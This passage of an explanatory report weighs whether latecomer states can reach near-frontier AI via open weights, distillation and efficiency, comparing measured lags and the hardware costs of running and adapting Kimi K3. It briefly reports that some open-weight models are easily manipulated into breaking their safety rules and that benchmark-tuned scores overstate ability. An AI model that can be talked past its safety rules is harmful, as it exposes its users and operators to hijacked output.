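# Open weights, distillation and algorithmic efficiency as routes for latecomer states to near-frontier AI

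## Latecomer states and their chances of reaching the frontier

In artificial intelligence (AI), a latecomer state is one whose laboratories do not set the frontier and began well behind it. The frontier means the most capable AI models at a given date or, in practice, the best that outsiders have been able to test. Almost every country is a latecomer. The companies that build frontier models are mainly in the United States and China, and policy writers tend to call the stronger of the other countries "middle powers". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but can still influence how companies deploy their models, through its market, regional standing or regulation. China is hard to classify because it has some of the world's strongest laboratories, but they started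 behind the American ones and have stayed behind, by an average of about seven months since 2023, according to the Epoch AI figure cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026).

Whether a latecomer could reach the frontier matters because some proposals for international agreements would reward states for not trying. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe a bargain in which frontier states promise others a portion of their financial windfalls and useful technologies in return for not pursuing risky development. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also treats shared AI resources as a way to draw in states that are not at the forefront. States that held back would probably have to accept a limit on the size of the models they train. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International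 Agreements About AI Development*, explain how inspectors could check such a limit by locating a country's AI chips and confirming that nobody is using them for a training run above the agreed size.

What does a state give up by signing? The textbook way to price an uncertain prize is to multiply its worth by the chance of getting it:

value given up = p × V

Here V is the value of success to the state, and p is the success estimate, the probability someone assigns to the state reaching a given level of AI by a given date. If success is worth 100 units, a state with a 2% chance gives up an expected 2 units, and a state with a 15% chance gives up 15. An offer worth 5 units would therefore look generous to the first state but poor to the second.

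Both percentages are made up for the example. The nearest public forecast is Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), a question on a forecasting site about which organisation will first build AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Its 61 forecasters gave Alphabet 34.6%, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%, which leaves 26% for all other developers, including other American ones. Being first is much harder than reaching a given level later, so a small share in that forecast is compatible with a fairly large p. The formula only works if p and V refer to the same success.

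A fuller version of the calculation appears in the literature on AI treaties. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model two rival powers, each deciding whether to keep an agreement or break it in secret. They set the worth of keeping it at 1 and value breaking it at

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D)

where U(W) is the worth of winning the race that follows, P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and P(W | D) is the chance that the side that breaks away first goes on to win. Losing counts as zero. With U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 10%, breaking away pays only for a state that has a better than 74% chance of winning.

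Aarne and Petrie had great powers in mind, but their calculation can also be applied to a latecomer. A 2% chance of winning gives 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.02, or 0.027, and a 15% chance gives about 0.2. Both are far below the 1 that the agreement offers, although that 1 assumes a fairly equal agreement, which a weak state may not get. Aarne and Petrie even consider a case in which the laggard, rather than the leader, offers concessions to bring an unwilling leader in.

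V is no more certain than p. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a proposed pause between two countries, sets the strategic prize at four times the value of everything else and states that no evidence guides either number. But p enters the product directly, so underestimating it by a factor of seven makes the sacrifice look one-seventh of its true size.

Bargaining over nuclear weapons raises a similar problem. Spaniel (2019) models a state that could build them and a rival that would rather make concessions than let it. If building costs enough, the state decides against it without a deal. If the cost falls in a middle range, the rival immediately offers concessions "commensurate with the value of the program", and the state accepts. A credible threat of preventive war also stops the state from building. The same logic would hurt latecomers in AI, because a state that everyone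 believes incapable of building the technology has nothing to give up in exchange for concessions. Stanford FSI's *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, the abstract of a talk by Spaniel, covers the case where the rival is unsure what the state can do. Even the rival's best offer may then leave some chance that the state goes ahead, so leading AI states also have reason to estimate p accurately.

The form of compensation can also change the laggard's odds. Dennis and colleagues point out that shared technology could narrow the leader's advantage, raise those odds and tempt the laggard into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

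### How a leading model is made

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to predict the next piece of a text from the preceding text. Developers build these models in stages.

Pretraining comes first. The developer gathers trillions of words from web pages, books and computer code and cuts them into short pieces called tokens. The model predicts each next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts every parameter slightly to make the right token more likely. After enough repetitions, the model has learned grammar, many facts and some ability to reason. Pretraining needs thousands of specialised chips wired together to work as one machine for weeks or months, the electricity to run them, a huge and well-cleaned body of text, and engineers who can keep the run from failing.

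The standard measure of the work involved is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

because each token costs about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out the adjustments. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵, some 10,000 times the figure for GPT-2 four years before, and considers another jump of that size possible by 2030. For a sense of scale, 10,000 chips that each complete 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 58 days for a run the size of GPT-4's.

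The next stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts at each task, usually writing out its working (a reasoning trace) before the final answer. An automatic checker scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This stage also requires chips and electricity, since the model has to generate every attempt. The developer needs tasks and reliable checkers more than text, and building good ones takes skilled staff a lot of time.

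The developer then runs the model for users, a stage called inference. Generating one answer takes little computation, roughly two operations per parameter for each token in a model that uses all its parameters every time, but serving millions of users all day takes far more. Inference requires chips, electricity and staff for as long as the service lasts, but little new data. The developer's revenue comes from this stage.

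The final training run is a modest part of the cost of developing a frontier model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that a cluster of chips costs around ten times as much as a developer's training run on it. In *The Moonshot*, an essay on what middle powers would need to build a frontier laboratory, Leicht (2026) argues that the few million dollars often quoted for a Chinese model's final run is a badly misleading figure. A laboratory also needs compute for earlier experiments and for its researchers' AI coding agents, and training has become much more expensive since 2025.

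### Why estimates built on inputs come out low

One way to judge a state's chances is to compare its resources with those the leaders use. The consultancy BCG (2026) scores countries' resources on 19 variables under six headings: capital, talent, intellectual property, data, energy and compute. For comparison, Leicht estimates that a coalition of middle powers would have to spend roughly $500 billion over four years to reach the frontier.

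| Item | Leicht's guess |
|---|---|
| Chips and secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Rented compute until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Electricity supply and grid | $13 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying up existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents | $3 billion |
| Spending to keep voters and host regions on side | $80 billion |

The hardware budget covers about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, which would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts. The staff budget covers about seven founders, 150 senior researchers and 3,000 technical staff, many of whom the project would have to recruit from American laboratories. Leicht says he is not an expert on chips or data centres and claims only that his estimate is the right order of magnitude. Even a third of that estimate would be more than most governments have ever spent on one technical project.

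Most countries own very little AI compute. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's total at about 75%, and the Paris Peace Forum's summary of the same report gives China 15% and the European Union 5%. All other countries share the remaining 5%. Older data on supercomputers in general show a similar concentration. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) finds that four countries held 74% of the capacity on the Top500 list in 2023, and that the top 5% of countries had increased their share from 58% to 65% in thirty years. That list covers far more than AI chips, so it is only a rough guide to AI compute.

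Staff are the exception. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* claims that the countries outside the United States and China together have a majority of the world's top researchers. But no one of these countries has anything close to a majority, and researchers cannot train a large model without chips.

A state also needs all the inputs at once, which lowers estimates of its chances more than any single shortage would. Suppose it has an even chance of securing each of five inputs: chips, electricity, staff, money, and lasting political support. If those chances were independent, its chance of securing all five would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The true figure on these assumptions would be higher, because money buys chips and attracts staff. But someone who considers the inputs one by one will easily arrive at an estimate in the low single digits.

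The frontier is also moving. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* describes a gap that compounds because American companies use their best models to improve the next generation, put their revenue into more compute and can restrict what competitors may use. A state that takes four years to assemble the inputs needed today will have too little to reach the frontier by then.

Assessments of latecomers' chances are bleak, though few give a number. Leicht writes that "no single country could" carry out his own project. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), holds that no state outside the United States and China can realistically secure independent access to every layer of the technology, however much capital it deploys. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* assumes that middle powers lack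 the means to compete seriously. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* agrees about countries acting alone but argues that a group of them could pool enough compute, talent and data to build a competitive model. Leicht guesses that a fully funded coalition would need some months after its first data centres open to produce a rudimentary model a few months behind the frontier, and perhaps two years from launch to produce a frontier model, if things go well. He sees money and politics as the main obstacle, more than any secret know-how.

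These judgements are reasonable estimates of whether a state could repeat the leaders' work using its own chips, data, staff and electricity. But a low chance of doing so implies a low p only if there is no other way to reach the frontier.

### Three routes that need fewer inputs

Open weights are the most direct shortcut. Some developers let anyone download and run a model's trained parameters, though they usually don't release the training data or the full training code. Heim and Pilz note in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that such a release lets others use a model without investing in the compute to train it. A latecomer state would still need chips and electricity to run the model.

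Distillation means training a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. It mainly reduces the data and staff time needed, because the teacher's outputs replace examples that people would otherwise write. It can also save some of the compute that learning by trial and error would take.

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability obtained from a given amount of training compute, and it rises as methods and data improve. A state that adopts better methods needs fewer chips and less electricity to train an equally capable model, although the leaders can adopt the same methods.

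## What near-frontier means and how far behind the followers are

The chance that a state catches up depends on which of at least four things "catching up" means: possessing a near-frontier model, being able to produce one, keeping pace with each new generation, or leading. A model is near-frontier here if it matches, on a broad measure, the best model available at most twelve months earlier. Twelve months is a working threshold, and a stricter one would change some of the answers below.

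### Possessing, producing, keeping pace and leading

Suppose a state downloads a near-frontier model and runs it in a government data centre, but has neither the staff nor the chips to retrain it. The state now has a near-frontier model that its ministries and companies can use and that no foreign supplier can switch off. But unless someone releases a stronger model that the state can download, its lag grows by a month every month, and within a year its model is no longer near-frontier.

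A state whose citizens only have accounts with a foreign developer has even less. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration banned non-Americans from using Fable 5, the newest model from the American company Anthropic, which responded by switching off access for everyone.

Production means that a state's own laboratories can train a near-frontier model. If a national laboratory downloads a model, trains it a little further on local-language text and releases it under a national name, that is closer to possession. The result may be useful, but almost nothing would be left without the original. It is harder to classify a laboratory that trains a model from scratch but learns from a foreign model's answers or rents chips abroad. Such a laboratory can clearly produce a model today, but whether it can produce the next one depends on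 suppliers who may cut it off. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* relayed a Reuters report that the Chinese developer Zhipu had delayed its releases because it could get fewer advanced chips.

Keeping pace means holding the lag roughly steady over several generations, which requires a follower to improve as fast as the leader. Meta matched the leaders once and then fell behind. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI compared models on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score per model. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, rated level with the best closed model then available. Less than nine months later Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which scored about 134, a level OpenAI had passed almost seven months earlier. A state with Meta's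 record would have had a near-frontier model on both dates but would not have kept pace.

Leading means having the most capable model of all, which is easy to confuse with being first in a smaller category. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. It was probably the strongest open-weight model in the world at the time, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government. Closed American models were still well ahead of it.

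A state that leads can also produce a near-frontier model, and a state that produces one possesses it. So the probabilities have a fixed order:

p(possess) ≥ p(produce) ≥ p(lead)

A 2% chance of leading is therefore only a lower limit on the chance of producing or possessing a near-frontier model, and it can't serve as p for either.

### How to compute a lag

The lag is the time between the earliest date on which a leader reached the follower's score on some test or index and the date of the comparison. The capability gap is the leader's score minus the follower's on the same day. On a graph of scores over time, the lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines and the capability gap is the vertical distance.

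For example, in the data Epoch AI published with its May 2026 update, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6 on the ECI. The frontier had passed that level on November 18, 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind the frontier when it came out. The best closed model at that point, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 157.7, so the capability gap was about 6 points.

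Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The capability gap jumped to almost 8 points, but the lag grew by only three days. Over the next five weeks neither side improved its best score, so the gap stayed the same while the lag grew to more than six months. A leader's release widens the gap at once but affects the lag only later, when the follower has to match the new score. Meanwhile, the lag keeps growing until the follower releases a better model.

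A six-month lag is a small difference in ability when the leaders are improving slowly and a large one when they are improving fast. Kimi K2.6's five-month lag means that the leaders had reached its level of ability five months earlier. Moonshot would take another five months to reach the April frontier only if it improved as fast as the leaders just had.

Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and an average capability gap of 8 ECI points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11) from January 1 to May 28, 2026. These two numbers seem inconsistent, because the frontier has recently risen by about 15 points a year on this index, or only about 5 points in four months. Epoch AI compares 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

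Most of the discrepancy comes from how Epoch AI treats ties. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI resamples its benchmark results many times and recalculates every model's score each time. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older leader if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples. This standard is generous, because a model that is probably worse than an older leader can still count as its equal. If Kimi K2.6 had qualified as level with Gemini 3 Pro, the comparison would have moved to the next record-setting release, on December 11, and the lag would have been more than three weeks shorter.

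The capability gap has no such allowance, since Epoch AI subtracts one score from the other. When it required the open-weight model to score strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. At 15 points a year, six months correspond to 7.5 points, close to the 8 that Epoch AI measured. The small remaining difference is unsurprising, because the frontier rises in jumps and 15 points a year is an average.

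Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, used the same rule. Under it, DeepSeek-V2 counted as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. The headline lag was three months, or 3.5 in the detailed calculation, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3. The average capability gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14 because open-weight models had at times closed it completely. The later estimate of four months is well within the earlier interval for the lag, so the two studies are weak evidence that followers have fallen further behind.

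### Public and private tests

DeepSeek released its open-weight V4 Pro in April 2026 with test results suggesting it was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI (2026) ran its own tests and found V4 Pro closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI treated the models as students and the test tasks as exam questions. In its statistical model, each AI model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is

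pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fitted the results, giving equal weight to five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, then the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. On an easier task that V4 Pro solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5's success rate should be only about nine percentage points higher.

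That is one reason why the choice of tests has such a large effect:

| Test | What it covers | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 74% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 78% |
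| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 71% |

The puzzles and PortBench are non-public, so developers can't train on the questions. But the hacking challenges come from a public platform, and V4 Pro did badly on those too. DeepSeek's report left out all three, so the model looked better there partly because of which tests DeepSeek reported, in addition to any practice on published questions. CAISI committed to its set of tests before it saw the results. But it is an agency of the leading state testing a rival's product, and most of its nine tests are public, so outside confirmation would be useful.

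Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment used 17 benchmarks to measure how long open-weight models took to pass scores that closed models had already passed. Hindustan Times reports that he estimated Chinese models were four to six months behind American ones on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. His explanation is that Chinese laboratories, perhaps without meaning to, "teach to the test". Published questions and answers spread online and end up in training text, and a developer that checks its progress on the same public tests every week will tend to keep whatever raises those scores.

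Epoch AI accepts that this probably makes its estimate too low. Its tie rule accounts for two of the four months between its figure and CAISI's, and the choice of tests probably explains much of the rest. The timing of the measurements would by itself make Epoch AI's estimate higher than CAISI's. Epoch AI averages over every day, including the weeks when followers release nothing new, whereas CAISI compared V4 Pro with the frontier at about the time of its release, when a follower's lag is shortest.

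Results from private tests are the better guide for a government deciding how far to rely on a downloaded model, because most of the government's tasks will not appear on any published test. A lag of eight months is therefore a more prudent assumption than four, although the eight-month estimate is based on a small number of private tests.

### One model can have several lags

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old when GLM-5.2 came out, and similar in cyber skills to Opus 4.6, which was four months old. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 fell between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 60% for the older Opus 4.6.

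Lags can differ a lot even within one field. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, put the cyber lag at four to seven months in July 2026. The institute tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program, and on several simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models four months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro about as well as one five months older.

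The models did worse on the network attacks. On one that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did less well than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new. V4 Pro's lag on this attack was therefore at least seven months and probably longer, which would put it outside the headline range of four to seven. UK AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it loses track during a long task. The second explanation would matter far beyond cyber, since many valuable uses of AI involve long tasks.

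Moonshot was due to release the weights of a stronger model, Kimi K3, at the end of July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The best Chinese result on this attack thus rose by six steps between two models that came out a month apart. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts. On a separate test of 41 software weaknesses, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so on 20 on average. The assessment doesn't give the date on which a leading model first reached step 17 of the attack, which is needed to calculate a lag.

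Epoch AI has since made its own cyber index. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scores at the level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier. Tom's Hardware later described this as a six-to-seven-month gap "in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5, but Barry measured only cyber skills. UK AISI explicitly warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests, and the same caution applies to Barry's result.

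### Who counts as a follower

Some of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, and others compare China with the United States. The two lags differed widely for most of the period since 2023. Epoch AI estimated the average Chinese lag at seven months, twice the 3.5 months it found for open-weight models over nearly the same years. One reason is that some of the best open-weight models were American. When Llama 3.1-405B matched the frontier in 2024, it eliminated the open-weight lag but didn't change the Chinese one.

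By spring 2026 the two comparisons were nearly the same, because the best Chinese model was also the best open-weight model. In Epoch AI's May data, Kimi K2.6 was the highest-scoring open-weight model and outscored Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max. The comparisons could diverge again if an American company released a stronger open-weight model or a Chinese company stopped releasing the weights of its best model.

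A latecomer state needs to keep the two comparisons apart. The open-weight lag measures how far behind the frontier a state would be if it ran the best downloadable model, which any state with enough chips can do. The Chinese lag measures how far behind one very large latecomer is when it builds models in its own laboratories, so it is weak evidence of whether Brazil or Poland could do the same.

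Every published lag also depends on which models outsiders can test. Epoch AI notes that leading closed laboratories don't always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, business or competition. If a leader uses a finished model privately for three months before releasing it, a lag counted from the release date will be up to three months too short. Followers may also hold models back, so the error is the leader's delay minus the follower's. An unreleased model far above anything the follower has reached makes the true capability gap larger, but it doesn't affect the lag until the follower gets near that level.

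Missing data and limited testing effort can also make followers look worse than they are. Epoch AI scores only models with enough public results, and its May 2026 data had no score for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released a month earlier. In October 2025 it cautioned that the gap then probably looked too large because several new open-weight models had no score yet. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models it tested and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

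### The estimates side by side

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 used other organisations' data to estimate that open-weight models were four to eight months behind, and found that the lag had narrowed over two years. In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and called it the most capable Chinese model so far, though still behind the leading American ones.

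| Source and date | Who follows whom | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models behind the frontier, 2023–2025 | Broad index, near-ties count as caught up | 3 months |
| UK AISI, December 2025 | Open-weight models behind closed ones | Other organisations' data | 4–8 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro behind US models | Nine tests in five fields, two of them non-public | About 8 months |
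| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models behind closed ones, January–May 2026 | Broad index, near-ties count as caught up | 4 months (6 without the tie rule) |
| Tveit Ihle, before June 2026, in Hindustan Times | Chinese models behind US ones | Public tests; private tests | 4–6 months; 8–10 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 behind US models | Broad tests; cyber tests | About 6 months; about 4 months (from release dates) |
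| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro behind closed models | Short cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 months |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 behind US models | Two cyber tests | Scores only |
| Mozilla, September 2026, in Tom's Hardware | Open-weight models behind the frontier | Not stated | 3–6 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 behind closed models | Cyber index | 6–7 months |
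| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | Chinese models behind Western ones | Projection | Up to 9 months |

The table doesn't show a trend from top to bottom, because nearly every row uses different tests. The safest comparisons over time come from organisations that repeated their own measurement, and these disagree. Epoch AI's estimate of the broad lag rose from three months to four, a change too small to trust. UK AISI's estimate of the cyber lag fell from between six and ten months through most of 2025 to between four and seven in July 2026. The institute adds that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps in cyber skill that two American models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

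The nine months in the last row are a forecast. Tom's Hardware starts from Mozilla's three to six months and argues that tighter rules on renting chips and stronger defences against distillation could stretch the lag to nine. It cites no measurement or calculation for that number. It also reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47 on an index run by the research firm Artificial Analysis. That gap is wide, but the firm had recently changed its method in a way that moved Chinese models down slightly. The gap also can't confirm a nine-month lag without the date on which a leading model first scored 47. The forecast may prove correct, but it currently has much less evidence behind it than CAISI's eight months or Tveit Ihle's eight to ten.

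All the measured lags, including those from private tests, are under the twelve-month threshold, so the best open-weight models of 2026 count as near-frontier. With a six-month threshold, the answer would depend on which tests one trusted. Even with the twelve-month threshold, a downloaded model doesn't stay near-frontier for long. If its lag is four months on the day of the download, the state has eight months before it needs a better one. If the lag is eight to ten months, as the private tests indicate, the state has two to four months.

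## Open weights: what a released model gives a state and what it leaves out

An open-weight download consists of very large files of numbers (the model's trained parameters) and a small file that describes how they fit together. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* explains that anyone with these files can run the model on their own computers without the developer's supervision and adapt it to build new systems.

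ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that an open-weight release usually lacks the code needed to rebuild the model. Open-source software comes with that code, so people overstate what is released when they call these models "open source", as they often do and as Yicai's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* does.

Licences vary too. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) warns that downloading a model doesn't necessarily bring unrestricted rights to modify it or pass it on. Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model, under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows almost any use, including commercial use. Moonshot released Kimi K3 under its own licence, which Yicai describes as a modified version of the permissive MIT licence, but *Kimi K3 — Research Notes & Open-Source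 Capability Inventory* finds it more restrictive than the licences on the code released with the model. A government should read those terms before it builds a public service on the model.

The user of a paid service sends text to the developer's computers and gets an answer back, but never receives the weights. The developer or its government can cut off access at any time. According to *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho, 2026), the reported American export controls behind the Fable 5 shutdown lasted from June 12 to 30, 2026.

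A state can also rent an open-weight model from a company other than its developer. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that any company with servers can host one, and that competition among hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. If one host cuts a customer off, another can take over.

Stolen weights are the same kind of file as released ones, but the thief has no licence and may lack the software to run them. No reputable company will host them, and using them in a public service would expose the theft. A theft also gives the model to one state rather than to everyone.

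### Running the model

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot distributes them at 4 bits each, or half a byte:

2.8 × 10¹² parameters × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

The number format adds a shared scaling factor for every 32 parameters, which brings the total to about 1.5 terabytes. The chips also need working memory for each conversation in progress, and longer conversations need more. K3 accepts up to a million tokens at a time.

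A standard server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, is too small for the model, so a state would need two. A server with eight of the newer B300 chips has about 2.3 terabytes, enough for the model and about 0.8 terabytes of working memory. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's download page, lists one compatible machine, a Dell server with B300 chips. US export controls may prevent some states from buying either chip.

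K3 needs less computation per token than its size suggests because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its parameters belong to 896 separate blocks, called experts, and the model selects only 16 of these for each token. It therefore uses 104 billion parameters per token, under 4% of the total. But the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory.

One server is enough for a pilot project, but a ministry needs more. How many more depends on how many tokens per second a server can generate for all its users together, which is uncertain. A cautious guess for an eight-chip B300 server is 3,000. At that rate, if 10,000 officials each need 20,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, the ministry needs about 7,000 tokens a second, or between two and three servers. Six would be sensible to allow for busy hours and breakdowns.

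Suppose 5 million people in a country of 50 million each use the model for 10,000 tokens a day. The average load is about 580,000 tokens a second. If the peak is three times the average, the service needs about 580 servers, or 4,600 chips, which would draw around 8 megawatts before cooling. That is a serious national project, but only about 0.15% of the 3 million chips in Leicht's budget for a frontier laboratory. Heavy use of agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, could multiply the requirement.

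Owning the servers may not save money. The Indian Express reports that Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written for its K3 service. At that price the ministry's answers would cost $3,000 a day, or $750,000 over 250 working days, plus the charge for text the model reads. Six servers at half a million dollars each would cost $3 million before electricity and staff. For a ministry of this size, the better reasons to own servers are confidentiality and security of supply.

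The staff must also protect the system. The Manhattan Institute cites independent tests in which Chinese open-weight models were far easier than American ones to hijack or manipulate into breaking their safety rules. According to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), DoorDash, an American delivery company that uses Kimi, treats all output from such models as untrusted and checks that nobody has altered the model files. A ministry would need staff who can take the same precautions.

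Smaller models avoid most of these costs. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reports that Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and runs on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for such cards match the frontier of a year or less earlier. A state that can accept a model close to the twelve-month threshold may need very little hardware.

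### Changing the model

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on examples of what its user wants, such as correct answers to questions about national tax law. It takes little compute. By the rule of thumb for training compute, fine-tuning K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, on 100,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations in total.

Memory is the harder problem. The usual method stores about 16 bytes per parameter, because it keeps each parameter at two levels of precision, along with the latest correction and two running averages of past corrections. K3 would therefore need 45 terabytes, which takes at least 156 B300 chips to hold. Those chips could finish the arithmetic in under twenty minutes. Another method freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on, often less than 1% of the model's size. It needs little more memory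 than running the model, so two or three servers may be enough. Writing and checking the examples will probably cost more than the computing.

A state whose language the model handles badly can continue its pretraining on local text. Training on 100 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² operations, which 500 chips, each completing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would finish in about three and a half days. Faults and test runs add time, so a month is a safer plan. Many languages don't have 100 billion tokens of clean text. Engineers must also keep the model from losing old skills. They normally do this by mixing in some of the original training data, but the developer hasn't released it, so they have to guess at a substitute.

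Further reinforcement learning is harder still. If a state has 10,000 tasks with automatic checkers, and the model makes 64 attempts at each using 20,000 tokens an attempt, it will generate 12.8 billion tokens. At the speed assumed earlier, 500 chips would take about 19 hours to generate them and another 11 to adjust the parameters. A useful run repeats this many times, so it takes weeks of computing in addition to the work of building the tasks. Companies do build on downloaded models, however. According to Uren, Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the base for its own coding model.

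A state can also leave the downloaded model unchanged and use it as a teacher for distillation. No foreign company can then cut off access to the teacher's answers, though the licence may limit how the state uses them.

The table gives rough requirements for a model of K3's size. The staff figures are guesses and indicate only the order of magnitude.

| Use | Hardware | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Run it for 10,000 officials | About 6 eight-chip servers | About a dozen engineers |
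| Run it for 5 million daily users | About 580 servers | A hundred or more |
| Fine-tune with a small add-on | 2–3 servers for a few days | A few engineers, plus people to write examples |
| Fine-tune every parameter | At least 156 chips for a few days | About ten engineers, plus people to write examples |
| Continue pretraining on 100 billion tokens | 500 chips for up to a month | Ten to thirty, including language specialists |
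| Further reinforcement learning | 500 chips for several weeks | Dozens, including people to build tasks |
| Use it as a teacher | Servers to write the answers, plus chips to train the student | Depends on the student |

Many middle-income states could afford every item in the table except perhaps the second. They would find it harder to hire engineers who have done this work before, because they are scarce and private companies pay them well.

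### What the download leaves out

Training data is the largest omission. The weights contain what the model learned from its training text but not the text itself, and nobody can recover all of that text from them. A state that wants to train its own model must gather and clean trillions of tokens itself.

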